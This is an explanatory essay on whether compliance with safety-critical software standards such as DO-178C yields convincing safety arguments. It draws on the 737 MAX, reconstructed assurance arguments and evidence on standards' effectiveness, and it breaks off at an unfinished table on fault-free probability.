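# Assurance uncertainty: does following safety standards still yield convincing safety arguments as systems grow more complex?

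## Safety standards, safety cases and assurance uncertainty

A safety standard is an agreed document on how to develop a system whose failure could injure or kill people. It sets out the activities developers should carry out, the evidence they should produce and the criteria the results must meet. IEC 61508 covers electrical and electronic safety systems across industry, ISO 26262 covers those in road vehicles, and DO-178C covers software in aircraft. A developer complies with a standard when an assessor judges that the developer has met its requirements, and regulators often take that judgement as grounds for believing that the system is safe. If a developer has done everything a standard requires, how much reason is there to believe that the system is safe?

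Inferring safety from compliance means presuming that a process which follows the standard will produce a sufficiently convincing safety argument. Burton, Zou and Shahbeigi Roudposhti (2025), in *Effective and reflective assurance for AI-based autonomy*, describe assurance gaps that engineers would have to close for autonomous AI-based systems to match the integrity of conventional safety-critical ones. They argue that some uncertainty will remain regardless, because the systems and their surroundings are complex, and call for a reflective and iterative approach that makes clear how strong or weak the safety claims are. If they are right, the presumption should weaken as systems grow more complex and include components that learn their behaviour from data instead of following written rules. *The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases* (2025) describes a similar problem with the loss of control.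 Established standards centre on a high degree of control over the system, while AI is now taking over tasks such as clinical diagnosis and driving in open traffic.

The step from compliance to safety can fail even in a system with no learned component. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) certified Boeing's 737 MAX airliner in March 2017. Crashes in October 2018 and March 2019 killed 346 people. According to the House Transportation Committee's *Final Committee Report*, written by the committee's Democratic staff, both Boeing and the FAA suggested afterwards that the certification had complied with FAA regulations. The committee's chairman, Peter DeFazio, said the aircraft "was compliant and not safe", as quoted in WHYY's public radio report *Congressional inquiry faults Boeing and FAA failures*.

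The Boeing 737 MAX is imperfect evidence that complying with standards can fail to ensure safety. The Joint Authorities Technical Review's *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019), produced by specialists from the FAA, NASA and nine foreign aviation authorities, found that some available regulations and methods on system integration and human factors were not applied in the aircraft's certification, or were only partly applied. Some of the rules that did apply dated from 1967, when the original 737 was certified, because a modified design need not always meet the newest ones. The aircraft therefore complied with the rules that applied to it, but these were not always the best available. The panel's covering letter nevertheless concludes that as systems become more complex and interact in unforeseeable ways, regulations become less likely to cover every scenario, and compliance with all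 of them "does not necessarily ensure safety". Two crashes of one model cannot establish how often compliant systems are unsafe.

### What a standard contains

DO-178C, for example, lists objectives, which state what must be true of the software and its development. It also describes activities that may achieve the objectives and names the "data items", such as test procedures and test results, that hold the evidence. The report from Explicate '78, a NASA and FAA project that studied the standard, treats the activities only as suggestions, because a developer may use alternatives if the certification authority approves. Some objectives concern the product, such as the finished code's compliance with the high-level requirements. Others concern the process, such as the rule that every version of every controlled item must carry an unambiguous label. Without these labels, nobody could be sure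 which version of the software a test result applies to.

The number of objectives a developer must meet depends on the integrity level, a grade of rigour that rises with the harm a failure could do. DO-178C has five, which it calls software levels. Level A, for software whose misbehaviour could have the worst effects on the aircraft, has the most rigorous objectives, and Level E has none. The objectives build up in steps between them. Level D has only two planning objectives, and Level C adds objectives for low-level requirements, the detailed specifications from which programmers write code. IEC 61508 has safety integrity levels (SILs) numbered 1 to 4, with 4 the strictest.

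A software level specifies the amount of effort and checking required rather than a measured failure rate. The presumption that following a standard makes software safe includes the belief that more of the prescribed effort leads to fewer dangerous failures.

### Prescriptive and goal-based standards

A prescriptive standard sets out the steps developers must follow and the evidence they must produce, and an assessor checks that they have done so. Compliance can then become the stated aim of the process. For example, Nicholas Robinson, director general of civil aviation at Transport Canada, told the House of Commons transport committee that the aim of certifying an aircraft is to ensure that it complies with Canada's airworthiness standards and regulations.

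A goal-based standard specifies what developers must demonstrate and lets them choose how. They must make a safety argument, the reasoning that links evidence and stated assumptions to the claim that the system is acceptably safe. The argument and its evidence together form a safety case ("assurance case" is the general term, which also covers properties such as security). Australian law, for instance, forbids building, operating, modifying or decommissioning an offshore petroleum facility without a safety case in force for that stage. British gas transporters can't transport gas until the regulator has accepted their safety case. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) reports that the practice has recently spread from industries like aerospace and nuclear power to the safety policies of the companies that build the most advanced AI models.

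Standards "essentially specify only the evidence to be produced", according to *Understanding and Evaluating Assurance Cases*, a NASA report, and the novelty of an assurance case is the explicit argument. In principle, this makes the goal-based approach quicker to adapt, because developers can fit the argument to their system and adopt a new technique without waiting for a committee to revise a standard. The second revision of DO-178 came out in December 1992, but the committee that wrote the third did not finish until November 2011, and it was instructed to stay compatible with the second wherever it could.

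The drawback of standards that require developers to demonstrate safety is that somebody has to judge every argument on its merits. These standards often give little guidance on how to tell whether a demonstration is robust enough. *Assurance Case Guidance* (2021), from the Assurance Case Working Group of the Safety-Critical Systems Club (SCSC), a British professional network, exists largely for this reason.

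Many standards mix the two approaches. ISO 26262 prescribes a development process and also requires a safety case, which should gather the documents that the process generates. This is sensible, but a developer could organise the documents correctly and wrongly assume that they amount to an argument. The SCSC Assurance Case Working Group warns against this habit of treating the case as a deliverable that discharges an obligation, when its purpose is to inform decisions such as whether to deploy the system.

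### The parts of a safety argument

*Addressing uncertainty in the safety assurance of machine-learning* (2023) uses the definition of assurance from the international standards body ISO: grounds for justified confidence that a claim has been or will be fulfilled. For example, a parent who wants such grounds for the claim that a bicycle is safe for a child to ride to school might reason as follows.

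| Element | Meaning | In the bicycle argument |
|---|---|---|
| Claim | A true-or-false statement that the argument should establish | The bicycle is safe for the child to ride to school. |
| Sub-claim | A lower claim that supports the one above it | The brakes stop the bicycle within three metres. |
| Evidence | Known facts that need no further argument | The repair shop's record of Saturday's brake test |
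| Warrant | The reason why the evidence or sub-claim supports the claim above it | The one serious danger on the route is a road crossing, and a rider who can stop within three metres can stop in time there. |
| Assumption | A statement that must hold for the claim to hold, and for which the argument offers no support | Nobody has damaged or altered the brakes since Saturday. |

Only the warrant connects the brake test record to the claim about safety. It is also the easiest part to leave out, because the parent may feel that the test record settles the matter. A neighbour who has seen lorries on the cycle path would object to the warrant. DO-178C leaves many of its own warrants unstated, as the next section explains.

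Goal Structuring Notation (GSN), which originated at the University of York in the early 1990s, is a way of drawing such arguments. The SCSC Assurance Case Working Group's *Goal Structuring Notation Community Standard* (2021) defines the symbols. Claims are called "goals" and go in rectangles. The top rectangle in the parent's diagram would hold the claim that the bicycle is safe for the child to ride to school. An arrow with a solid head, meaning "supported by", runs down from it to a parallelogram, the symbol for a strategy, which summarises the reasoning as "Argument from the ability to stop at the crossing". A second solid arrow runs from the parallelogram to the rectangle about the brakes, and a third runs from that rectangle to a circle, which refers to the evidence, here Saturday's test record. An arrow with a hollow head, meaning "in context of", leads sideways from the brakes rectangle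 to an oval marked A, which holds the assumption. Another oval, marked J for justification, can sit beside the parallelogram and explain why stopping at the crossing is enough.

The parallelogram and the J oval are both optional. GSN permits a bare arrow from one claim to another, which asserts that the lower claim is sufficient and gives no reason. A diagram can therefore obey every rule of the notation and contain no warrants. The SCSC Assurance Case Working Group is clear that drawing an argument in GSN does not establish its truth. The benefit is that a reader can see what there is to dispute. In one of its examples, the argument gives a primary protection system SIL 4 and a secondary one SIL 2, and the group notes that a reader could reasonably ask whether those levels suit the hazards. (The 2021 version also has symbols for recording such challenges, which a later section covers.)

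### Complexity, and two kinds of doubt

*Addressing uncertainty in the safety assurance of machine-learning* follows complexity science in calling a system complex if some of its behaviour emerges from the interactions between its parts and nobody can predict that behaviour from knowledge of the parts and their interactions alone. This definition is stricter than the everyday one, which covers anything with many parts.

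The 737 MAX probably does not meet this definition of complexity. A new function in its flight control computer, known as MCAS, could push the nose down without a command from the pilots, and it relied on only one of the aircraft's two angle-of-attack sensors, which measure the angle at which the wing meets the air. The Joint Authorities Technical Review found that the certification procedure for modified aircraft dealt well with separate changes but poorly with their cumulative effects and with interactions between systems. That finding suggests complexity, but the House Transportation Committee attributes the crashes to faulty assumptions, including how fast pilots would respond, and to a series of missed opportunities. This implies that a better analysis would have exposed the danger, which an analysis of the parts could not do for a system that is complex in the strict sense.

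This kind of complexity adds to assurance uncertainty, which is a lack of knowledge, and so of confidence, about whether a safety argument is complete and valid. A parent deciding whether a child can safely cycle to school may doubt the evidence if the shop tested the brakes on a dry floor and rain is forecast. The reasoning is open to doubt if it considers only the road crossing and there are other dangers. "Safe to ride to school" may be the wrong claim if the child will also ride home after dark. An argument that is good in September may be out of date by January, when the brake pads have worn.

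Whether a bicycle's brakes will fail on a hill is a question about the system, while whether a test gives good reason to think they will hold is a question about the argument. Researchers at the Universities of Virginia and York proposed in 2011 that engineers write two separate arguments, one that the system is safe and another that the first argument deserves confidence. Explicate '78 found that the objectives of DO-178C divide fairly neatly between the two. Hafver, McGeorge and colleagues (2025) also treat confidence as needing its own measure and a method for propagating it up through the argument.

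A safety argument can be weaker or stronger than the bicycle's actual safety justifies. If the shop loses its record, the brakes are as good as before, but the parent now has a weak argument that the bicycle is safe. If instead the record is genuine and the brakes are excellent, but the front fork has a crack, the bicycle is dangerous even though every piece of evidence is true and anyone who accepts the warrant will find the argument persuasive.

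The argument for the 737 MAX was persuasive in this way, even after the first crash provided strong evidence against it. The FAA responded to that crash by ordering changes to the flight manual but left the aircraft in service, and it prohibited flights in the United States only after the second crash. The Alan Turing Institute, a British research institute, teaches the idea of assurance using the example of a less patient customer, who demands a refund when a replacement car develops the same engine fault as the first and the sales advisor blames bad luck without evidence.

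Persuasiveness is thus a poor test of a safety case, and it should not be part of the definition either. A common definition calls for a case that is "compelling, comprehensible and valid". The Explicate '78 report, written for the FAA, omits those adjectives because a document can be presented as a good safety case and prove on evaluation to be none of these things. Rushby (2017), in *Assurance and Assurance Cases*, sets a stricter test for the argument itself, which must be indefeasible, meaning that no further information should be able to overturn it. The bicycle argument fails that test because inspecting the fork would reveal the crack. Checking that the parent had obtained a brake-test record in the proper form, which is roughly what a compliance check does, would not have revealed it.

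## How following a standard is supposed to produce a convincing argument

Standards for safety-related software share a line of reasoning that runs from the harm a system could do down to the tests on its code. An infusion pump, which delivers a drug into a patient's vein at a rate that a nurse types in, makes a simple example. Hawkins, Habli and Kelly (2013), in *The Principles of Software Safety Assurance*, describe a fault called key bounce, in which the software reads one keystroke as several, so an entry of 10 millilitres an hour can become 100. A developer following a standard would try to rule this out in roughly these steps:

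1. Analysts ask how the pump could harm a patient. They identify an overdose as a hazard and a misread keystroke as one way the software could cause it.
2. They give the software a safety requirement: each press of a key must enter one digit.
3. Programmers refine this into something they can code, such as ignoring any further signal from a key for a twentieth of a second after a press.
4. Reviewers check that the detailed rule meets the requirement, and testers check that the code follows the rule.
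5. The developer files the results as evidence that the pump will not overdose patients in this way.

If the requirements deal with every hazard, each refinement keeps their meaning, and the code does what the last refinement specifies, then the software is safe. If any step fails, the argument fails, and a check at another step cannot make up for it. For example, even a perfect test of the code does not help with a hazard that the analysts missed.

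### The 4+1 principles

Hawkins and colleagues find that four principles underlie this reasoning in software standards across industries. They call a fifth principle "4+1" because it governs how thoroughly developers must establish the other four.

| Principle | Typical measure | Treatment in DO-178C, IEC 61508 and ISO 26262 |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Software safety requirements address the software's contribution to system hazards. | Fault tree analysis, which works back from a hazard to the failures that could cause it | All three cover it, though DO-178C does so best alongside a companion standard for whole aircraft systems. |
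| 2. The intent of these requirements survives as developers break them down. | Traceability, a record linking each detailed requirement to the one it came from | All three require traceability but put little emphasis on intent. |
| 3. The software satisfies the requirements. | Testing | This is the core of all three. |
| 4. Developers identify and mitigate hazardous behaviour of the software. | Analysis of how the software could fail and what would follow | This gets the least attention. |
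| 4+1. Confidence in the other four matches the software's contribution to risk. | Integrity levels | All three have levels but set them differently. |

The principles are easier to state than to follow. In September 1993 a Lufthansa Airbus A320 landed at Warsaw in heavy rain, failed to slow down and hit an embankment, killing two of the 70 people on board. The aircraft's spoilers and thrust reversers help it brake on the runway, but deploying them in flight could be catastrophic, so a sound safety requirement allowed them to deploy only on the ground. The software used sensors to determine whether the aircraft had landed. In simplified form, the thrust reversers could deploy only if each of the two main landing gears carried a weight of over 12 tons. The spoilers could deploy if either that condition was met or the wheels were turning faster than 72 knots.

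The aircraft touched down banked to the right, with weight on only one landing gear, and the wheel on the ground slid over the water without spinning fast enough. Neither condition held, and the pilots could not override the software, which behaved exactly as specified. The detailed conditions no longer captured the intent of the original requirement. A traceability record could have correctly linked the conditions to that requirement without revealing the problem, because it shows where a requirement came from, not whether it still means the same thing as its source.

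Principle 4 concerns dangers that the design creates. In August 2005 a Boeing 777 flying from Perth to Kuala Lumpur gave its crew false indications, and its autopilot behaved dangerously. One of its accelerometers had failed four years earlier, and the software had correctly switched to a back-up. When the back-up also failed, the software returned to the first accelerometer because a restart had cleared the record of the fault. According to Hawkins and colleagues, the standards assign safety analysis to the system level and leave software developers to demonstrate correctness. DO-178C lets developers report safety issues back to the system level, but does not explicitly require them to look for new ones.

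The 4+1 principle allows engineers to match their effort to the risk. At the Sizewell B nuclear power station in Britain, an independent hard-wired system backs up the computerised system that protects the reactor. Engineers could therefore accept less confidence in the software than if it had worked alone.

All of the principles except the last assume that people can write down what the software must do and check the finished software against that description. A later section explains why this is difficult for components that learn from data.

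### The argument implicit in DO-178C

DO-178C mostly leaves out the reasons for its objectives. In *Explicate '78*, Holloway and Graydon (2018) wrote out the argument that would have to hold for the standard to achieve its purpose. They used the standard's own words wherever they could, speculated as little as possible, and finished writing the argument before they judged it. Where neither the standard nor its official supporting document, DO-248C, explained why some claims were enough to support another, they wrote a "trivial" warrant, which merely asserts that the claims are enough.

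The MITRE Corporation had earlier mapped the previous version, DO-178B, into an assurance case whose top claim was about compliance, namely that the developer had taken the standard's considerations into account. Holloway and Graydon's top claim is about the software, so their assurance case shows what is needed to get from compliance to that claim.

Their argument for Level D, the lowest level that has any objectives, goes as follows:

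- **Top claim:** the software performs its intended function at an acceptable level of safety for Level D.
  - **Requirements:** the high-level requirements are a satisfactory refinement of the system requirements allocated to the software.
    - They comply with the system requirements.
    - They are accurate and consistent.
    - Developers can trace them to the system requirements.
  - **Code:** the executable code is a satisfactory refinement of the high-level requirements.
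    - It complies with them.
    - It is robust, meaning that it also copes with abnormal inputs and conditions.
    - It is compatible with the computer it will run on.
    - The partitions that keep parts of the software separate are sound.
    - The files that hold its settings are correct and complete.

The top claim depends on both refinements, because code can fully satisfy the high-level requirements and still fail to do its job if those requirements misstate what the system needs.

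Both refinement claims are about correctness, but the top claim is about safety. Holloway's *Towards Understanding the DO-178C / ED-12C Assurance Case* (2012) states the warrant that connects them, one of the few with real content: if the requirements include everything necessary for safety, then software that meets them is safe. This holds for aircraft software, though not for software in general, because DO-178C assumes that a separate safety process has already found the hazards and turned them into requirements.

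The warrant for the claim about requirements is trivial because it is only an assertion, with no reason given, that showing compliance, accuracy, consistency and traceability is sufficient for Level D. In the bicycle example, this would be like writing "the brake test is sufficient" where the parent should explain about the road crossing. DO-178C does not define "accurate", so Holloway and Graydon had to add an assumption that everyone involved shares a definition from elsewhere. The evidence for all three claims is in a single data item, the Software Verification Results.

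In *The Interpretation and Evaluation of Assurance Cases*, Rushby (2015) guesses at the missing reasoning. He suggests that the core of this part of DO-178C is a check that the high-level requirements contain everything in the system requirements and nothing else. He reads some of the other objectives as ways to increase confidence in that check. For example, reviewers can check requirements more reliably if the requirements are verifiable. Holloway and Graydon also include verifiability in their reconstruction, but as part of the main argument rather than as a way to increase confidence in it.

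### The confidence argument

Evidence that the code passed its tests supports the main argument only if the tests were good and someone ran them on the right version of the code. Holloway and Graydon put such matters in a separate confidence argument. Its top claim is that the evidence justifies enough confidence in the software's correctness for Level D. Five supporting claims cover the adequacy of planning, checks on the verification work, configuration management, quality assurance and liaison with the certification authority. Configuration management, for instance, tracks every version of every item so that engineers can recreate an old version to investigate a fault.

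The confidence argument contains much of the standard. In *Making the Implicit Explicit* (2013), Holloway gave an initial classification of the 71 objectives for Level A, the strictest level. He expected 21 to appear in the main argument and 36 in the confidence argument, while the other 14 would supply context. Meeting an objective about test coverage gives people better grounds for believing that a program is correct. It is not part of what makes the program correct, because a program can be correct even if its tests never ran some of its statements.

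### What the higher levels add

Level C adds claims that the high-level requirements are verifiable, that they conform to the project's standards for writing requirements, and that their algorithms are accurate. It also adds checks on each step from the low-level requirements to the finished program and five more claims about planning.

Level B adds six objectives about verifiability and compatibility with the target computer. It also requires developers to meet a dozen objectives "with independence", which broadly means that someone other than the person who produced an item must check it. Level A adds nothing to the main argument, because Holloway and Graydon found that its objectives differ from Level B's only in matters of confidence.

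Test coverage shows how the levels build on each other and how much the reasons behind them vary. Developers write tests from the requirements, then measure how much of the code those tests exercised. Holloway compared what each level requires with the explanation in DO-248C.

| Level | What the tests must do | Reason in DO-248C |
|---|---|---|
| D | No structural coverage requirement | |
| C | Run every statement at least once | The committee "deemed" this satisfactory. |
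| B | Also make every decision in the code come out each possible way | The committee considered this sufficient for the greater hazard. |
| A | Also show that each condition within a decision can change the outcome by itself | This is a compromise between exploring all the logic and what is practical, based on experience from three aircraft programmes. |

The spoiler rule from the Warsaw accident is a decision with conditions about weight and wheel speed. Level A coverage would require tests showing that each condition can change the outcome on its own. Software that implemented the rule as written could pass all of these tests, because they compare the code with the rule and the fault was in the rule.

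### What the argument depends on

After writing out the whole argument, Holloway and Graydon made six observations about whether it was adequate. The most important is that the argument depends on the separate safety process, which supplies the safety requirements and decides the software's level. If that process wrongly assigns Level D to software whose failure could destroy the aircraft, developers who meet every Level D objective are still more likely to miss a critical error than if they had worked to Level A. Developers must send any new requirements they create back to the safety process for analysis. Holloway and Graydon ask whether the two processes can stay separate as software takes on more functions and becomes more entangled with the rest of the system.

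DO-178C is meant to ensure that developers implement the system requirements correctly, but it does nothing to make those requirements good. If the requirements don't address a known hazard, a developer who follows the standard may correctly implement bad requirements. People who work on aircraft software understand this well, but Holloway and Graydon warn that DO-178C alone would serve other industries poorly if their software developers usually write their own requirements.

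The argument also depends on the integrity of the data items. Under DO-178C, these should be unambiguous, complete, verifiable, consistent, modifiable and traceable, but no objective directly requires showing that the high-level or low-level requirements are complete. Holloway and Graydon had to record as an assumption that the data items have these six qualities. Some assessors may ask for more proof of them than others, which could partly explain why developers report such different amounts of work to gain approval.

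Recovering the warrants proved difficult and perhaps often impossible, partly because the people who wrote the standard did not agree on them. When the DO-178C committee tried to write a comprehensive rationale, its members agreed that nearly all the objectives were necessary but agreed little on why. They disagreed even more about the reasons for assigning objectives to particular levels. Holloway and Graydon believe that if they had filled the gaps with guesses, every reader would have found something to dispute.

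The objectives may still be good despite this disagreement, because people can have different sound reasons for supporting the same rule. DO-248C mentions several purposes for structural coverage analysis, including checking how thorough the tests were and exposing code that no requirement called for. The disagreement matters when, for example, a developer wants to replace coverage analysis with another technique, because the assessor has to know which purposes the replacement must serve. Researchers at the University of York and the company QinetiQ faced this problem when they tried to show that formal proof could be at least as convincing as the testing in DO-178B.

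Even a complete set of warrants would not settle whether the argument is adequate, because that depends on the specifics of a project. Holloway and Graydon find the main arguments generally adequate in the abstract, but the supporting arguments are harder to judge. If compliance, accuracy, consistency and traceability are enough to make the high-level requirements satisfactory at Level D, why does Level C demand three more claims? The answer depends on what an actual project's requirements and verification results contain, and on how much confidence the project needs. They therefore think the FAA is wise to approve software only as part of a specific product.

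Their last, more hopeful observation is that it seems feasible to replace the objectives with an alternative based on assurance cases. When they wrote, the FAA was already drafting a small set of "overarching properties" for this purpose, and Explicate '78 had contributed to the first draft.

### Where the presumption enters

The reconstruction of DO-178C makes it possible to state more exactly the presumption that links compliance to safety. A convincing argument that a system is acceptably safe needs three things:

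- **E**, the evidence, including the low-level claims that it directly supports
- **W**, the warrants that lead from E to the claim of safety
- **A**, the assumptions, such as that the safety process found all the hazards

A standard fixes in advance what E must be for every system in its scope. An assessor checks that E exists for a particular system and meets the standard's objectives. The standard leaves most of W unstated, and A comes from outside. To infer safety from compliance is therefore to presume that **for every system that complies, W and A hold.**

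The assessor still needs expertise to judge whether high-level requirements comply with system requirements, and can reject a developer's evidence. But the objectives do not require the assessor to judge whether compliance, accuracy, consistency and traceability are together enough, because that judgment is already built into the standard for every project.

Other kinds of standard need no such presumption. Graydon and Kelly (2013), in *Using Argumentation to Evaluate Software Assurance Standards*, compare DO-178B with the standard for XML, a format for exchanging documents between programs. The XML standard makes documents compatible by specifying features that anyone can see in them, such as tag syntax. Nobody can directly measure software's contribution to safety, so a safety standard has to specify properties of the software and its development that should lead to safety, and it is fit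 for purpose only if they do.

The gap is especially clear when safety requirements are quantitative. Engineers typically specify a whole system's safety integrity as a number, such as a failure rate (Habli, Hawkins and Kelly, *Software safety*, 2010), but nothing in the argument behind DO-178C converts completed objectives into a failure rate. Holloway and Graydon declined to quantify the strength of the argument because doing so would have required speculating about how effective each measure is.

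The presumption can fail in two ways. The committee's reasons may be bad, in which case the standard is weak for every system. Or the reasons may be good for the systems the committee had in mind but not for the one in front of the assessor. The latter is harder to notice, since the objectives and the paperwork look the same as before. Holloway makes a similar point about DO-178B. Its implicit argument appears to have been adequate so far, but without knowing the reasons for past success it is difficult to predict whether the success will continue. (European law also attaches a legal presumption of conformity to some standards, which a later section covers.)

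### Reasons to trust a standard anyway

Standards contain a great deal of experience. In 1862, 204 miners suffocated at Hartley Colliery in England when the beam of a pumping engine broke and blocked the only shaft. Britain then required every seam to have at least two shafts or outlets. A mine owner could rightly comply without reading any argument for the rule. Rushby, who recounts the case, says that the argument behind DO-178C "surely informed the committee deliberations", though the committee did not write it down. Much of the reasoning may also be available elsewhere. According to Holloway, DO-248C explains only what is specific to aircraft certification and refers readers to the public literature for standard software engineering.

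Rushby points out, however, that methods based on previous accidents do nothing to help engineers anticipate new ways a system can go wrong, and that this becomes a dominant concern as systems become more complex and less like their predecessors. The mining rule is easy to adapt because everybody knows why it exists. An engineer designing an unusual mine can ask whether miners would still have a way out and air to breathe if one shaft were blocked. An objective whose authors disagreed about its purpose is much harder to adapt.

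Rushby still has more confidence in the scrutiny a standard receives than in the scrutiny of an argument written for one system. Such an argument may have no reviewers apart from its developers and the certifying authority, and people tend to look for information that confirms what they already believe. Many people with different points of view review a standard. He therefore recommends that future versions of standards such as DO-178C be templates for assurance cases, which the community would examine intensively and developers would adapt to their systems. Chowdhury, Lin and colleagues apply this idea to road vehicles in *Principles for Systematic Development of an Assurance Case Template from ISO 26262*. A template would preserve the committee's experience and state the warrants so that reviewers can challenge them.

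Assessors also use judgement that a standard's text does not capture, for instance when a developer proposes an alternative to one of DO-178C's activities. A good assessor may notice that an objective makes little sense for a particular system and ask for something better. But this freedom also makes assessors inconsistent. Holloway and Graydon suspect that missing warrants contribute more to the differences developers notice between assessors than doubts about data items do. If the safety of the result depends on an assessor's unwritten reasoning, the assessor is supplying the warrant, and a certificate of compliance does not show how well they did so.

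Many regimes require an explicit safety case as well as compliance with standards. *Compliance with Standards or Claim-based Justification?* reports that British nuclear operators must produce safety cases to meet their licence conditions. Where a system's reliability depends significantly on software, the regulator's principles also call for compliance with appropriate standards. Requiring both is the best answer to the problem of missing warrants, provided the safety case explains why the evidence the standard requires is enough for this system, not just that the developer followed the standard.

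### Testing a standard by writing out its argument

Graydon and Kelly turned the reconstruction of a standard's argument into a general method for finding its weaknesses. It has three steps.

The analyst first writes out the standard's argument. At the top is the claim that people want compliance to support, even if the standard never states it. The standard's stated objectives become the claims below it, and the required evidence goes at the bottom. The analyst keeps the standard's wording where possible, especially where it is confusing, so that the argument reproduces any flaws in the standard.

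The analyst then criticizes the argument, looking for hidden assumptions, known fallacies, vague terms, missing evidence that would be useful, and supposedly independent lines of reasoning that share the same support. Graydon and Kelly hold that a standard should require every useful form of evidence unless its cost would be grossly disproportionate to the benefit, taking into account the remaining risk and the expected gain in confidence.

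Some of the flaws will be the analyst's own mistakes in capturing the argument, so in the last step, "issue sentencing", the analyst returns to the text and discards any issue that does not reflect a defect in the standard.

Graydon and Kelly tried the method on the Common Criteria, an international standard for evaluating the security of information technology. They found 173 issues and discarded 52. Of the remaining 121, 60 concerned missing or inadequate evidence, 28 misleading or inadequate explanations, and most of the other 33 vague language. For example, the standard requires some development tools to be "well-defined", which developers can show with clear documentation. But a compiler, which turns source code into a program, could have excellent documentation and still produce faulty programs. At one level, evaluators must do a "focused" search for vulnerabilities, and at higher levels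 a "methodical" one, but the standard defines neither word.

One of the issues is almost exactly the problem of the missing warrant. The Common Criteria lets whoever writes a product's security specification choose which assurance requirements to apply, and requires them to explain their choice. The explanation does not have to be convincing, because the standard's evaluation manual lets evaluators accept any explanation that is not obviously inconsistent with the rest of the specification. A reader could easily assume that an expert had judged the requirements appropriate, when the evaluator had only confirmed that an explanation was there.

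These results weaken the defence that community review will catch the important gaps, because the Common Criteria had already gone through several rounds of review and revision. The exact number of issues deserves less weight, because a single researcher who claimed no particular expertise in security did the work over several weeks. There is also no objective measure of how serious each issue is, and many of the complaints about missing evidence depend on the researcher's view of what is practical. Graydon and Kelly acknowledge that experienced evaluators might apply the standard correctly despite its flaws.

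The method requires the kind of judgement that Holloway and Graydon avoided in Explicate '78. That makes its findings easier to dispute but more useful to a committee, because each one identifies a specific passage to fix. Graydon and Kelly also looked briefly at two safety standards and expected the method to work on both. IEC 61508 explains the significance of its evidence in some detail. DO-178B explains much less; for instance, it requires developers to record, approve and implement changes without giving a reason. An analyst would have to make reasoned guesses about the purpose of such evidence, and Graydon and Kelly regard the lack of explanation as a defect in itself.

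## Evidence on whether safety standards work

Writing out a standard's argument can expose bad reasoning, but only evidence about outcomes can show whether software developed to the standard is safer. Fenton and Neil (1998), in *A Strategy for Improving Safety Related Software Engineering Standards*, came across more than 250 software engineering standards and found no evidence that any of them was effective. They were more concerned that committees generally write standards in a way that makes it impossible to find out whether they work. The requirements are often too imprecise to check objectively, and the wording avoids predictions about a system's risks. Daniels (2014), in *The Efficacy of DO-178B*, reported that there was still no public experimental data on that standard 22 years after its publication.

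In *Planning the Unplanned Experiment*, NASA researchers Graydon and Holloway call this kind of reliance on a standard an experiment. Developers build software, regulators accept it because it conforms, and everyone learns later whether the systems are safe. The experiment is unplanned because nobody arranged to collect the data that would show whether the standard made a difference. Graydon and Holloway organised a workshop in 2014 on how to plan it better.

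### What it means for a standard to work

Testing whether a safety standard works requires a definition of success, which standards rarely provide. ISO 26262, for example, offers guidance to "help avoid" certain risks but doesn't specify how much risk should remain. Graydon and Holloway sort the workshop's suggestions into four meanings of success.

| A standard works if it... | Difficulty |
|---|---|
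| reduces and bounds the uncertainty in a claim about the software's behaviour or safety | This is the most relevant meaning for deciding whether to deploy a system, but too little is known to say whether any standard achieves it. |
| makes developers less likely to make certain mistakes, or more likely to catch them | The mistakes come from past systems, so new techniques may bring others. |
| makes developers more competent, or keeps incompetent ones out | Several participants thought the best teams would build acceptably safe software without a standard. |
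| gives certifiers a tool for demanding safer designs or blocking unsafe systems | The result depends on how well certifiers judge safety for themselves. |

Only the first meaning directly supports inferring that a system is safe because it complies. Under the last meaning, a standard with vague and even useless objectives could still save lives, because a good assessor could refuse a certificate until the developer fixed a dangerous design. The same standard would achieve little at a company that assessed its own compliance.

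A standard that makes software correct may not make the system safe. Graydon and Holloway's example is a car radio that turns itself up as the car goes faster. The radio needs a data link to the engine controls, and an attacker might use that link to reach the lights or brakes even if the radio's software meets all its requirements.

### The safety record

The best argument for the standards used in aviation is that flying is very safe. According to the Joint Authorities Technical Review, airliners worldwide averaged one fatal crash for every 2.5 to 3 million flights over a five-year period. Daniels noted in 2014 that over 22,000 certified jets were in service and that nobody had attributed the loss of an aircraft in passenger service to software failure.

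Graydon and Holloway don't think this is conclusive. Conformance and safety could both result from a third cause, such as careful developers, who would tend to follow the rules and write good software. Pilots also account for some of the safety record. Daniels points out that in the Boeing 777 incident near Perth, the pilot disengaged the autopilot and landed normally. If crews are becoming less able to cope when automation fails, as Daniels fears, the record could worsen even if the software doesn't change.

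Nobody has measured the correlation between conformance and safety. Doing so would be difficult because developers have used several versions of each standard, anecdotes suggest that some assessors are more lenient than others, and the relevant accidents are extremely rare. Engineers would need about 3 billion hours of operation without a dangerous failure to be 95% confident that a piece of software fails dangerously less than once in a billion hours. A fleet of 1,000 aircraft, each flying 3,000 hours a year, would take 1,000 years to accumulate those hours. McDermid (2014), in *Nothing is Certain but Doubt and Tests*, considers it infeasible to demonstrate a correlation between standards and accidents.

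The record also depends on what people count as a software failure. Daniels cites a compendium of computer-related incidents, most of which resembled the Warsaw accident in that the software did what its requirements specified. By the same reasoning, the 737 MAX crashes might not count as software failures. DW's *Boeing and FAA at fault over 737 MAX certification* reports that investigators suspected MCAS, the aircraft's automatic nose-down function, had responded to a faulty sensor's false indication of a stall. The absence of losses from "software failure" is therefore good evidence that aircraft software meets its requirements, but weaker evidence that the requirements are safe.

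A good record is still a reason to trust new software that closely resembles the old. It gives less reason to trust a system with a more complex processor, more connections to other systems or more autonomy, and Graydon and Holloway warn that a standard may work less well for these. The record also doesn't show which objectives a committee should keep. People who want to cut costs argue that some of DO-178B's objectives are unnecessary, and Daniels worries that, because nobody knows why the standard works, the industry could drop one that matters.

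### From compliance to a probability of no faults

*Evaluating the Assessment of Software Fault-Freeness* (Rushby, Littlewood and Strigini, 2014) offers a theory of how compliance with DO-178C could justify confidence in safe operation. The theory has to connect the standard's objectives to the failure probabilities in aircraft safety requirements. Most of the work the standard prescribes is examining documents and code. Developers don't expect this work to find many faults, because finding them so late would cast doubt on the whole development process.

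Their answer is that the work raises the probability that the software has no faults at all, or at least none that could cause a failure of the severity in question. Call this probability p. If the software does have such a fault, let q be the probability that it fails on any one demand, such as a flight. Fault-free software survives every flight. Faulty software survives one flight with probability 1 − q, and n independent flights with probability (1 − q)ⁿ. Putting the two cases together gives:

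**P(no failure in n flights) = p + (1 − p)(1 − q)ⁿ**

The second term can't be negative, so the probability of survival is at least p, however many flights there are. (If q is an average over several possible values, the true probability is at least the formula's value.) Suppose faulty software would fail once in 10,000 flights.

| Number of flights | p = 0 | p = 0.9 | p = 0.99 |
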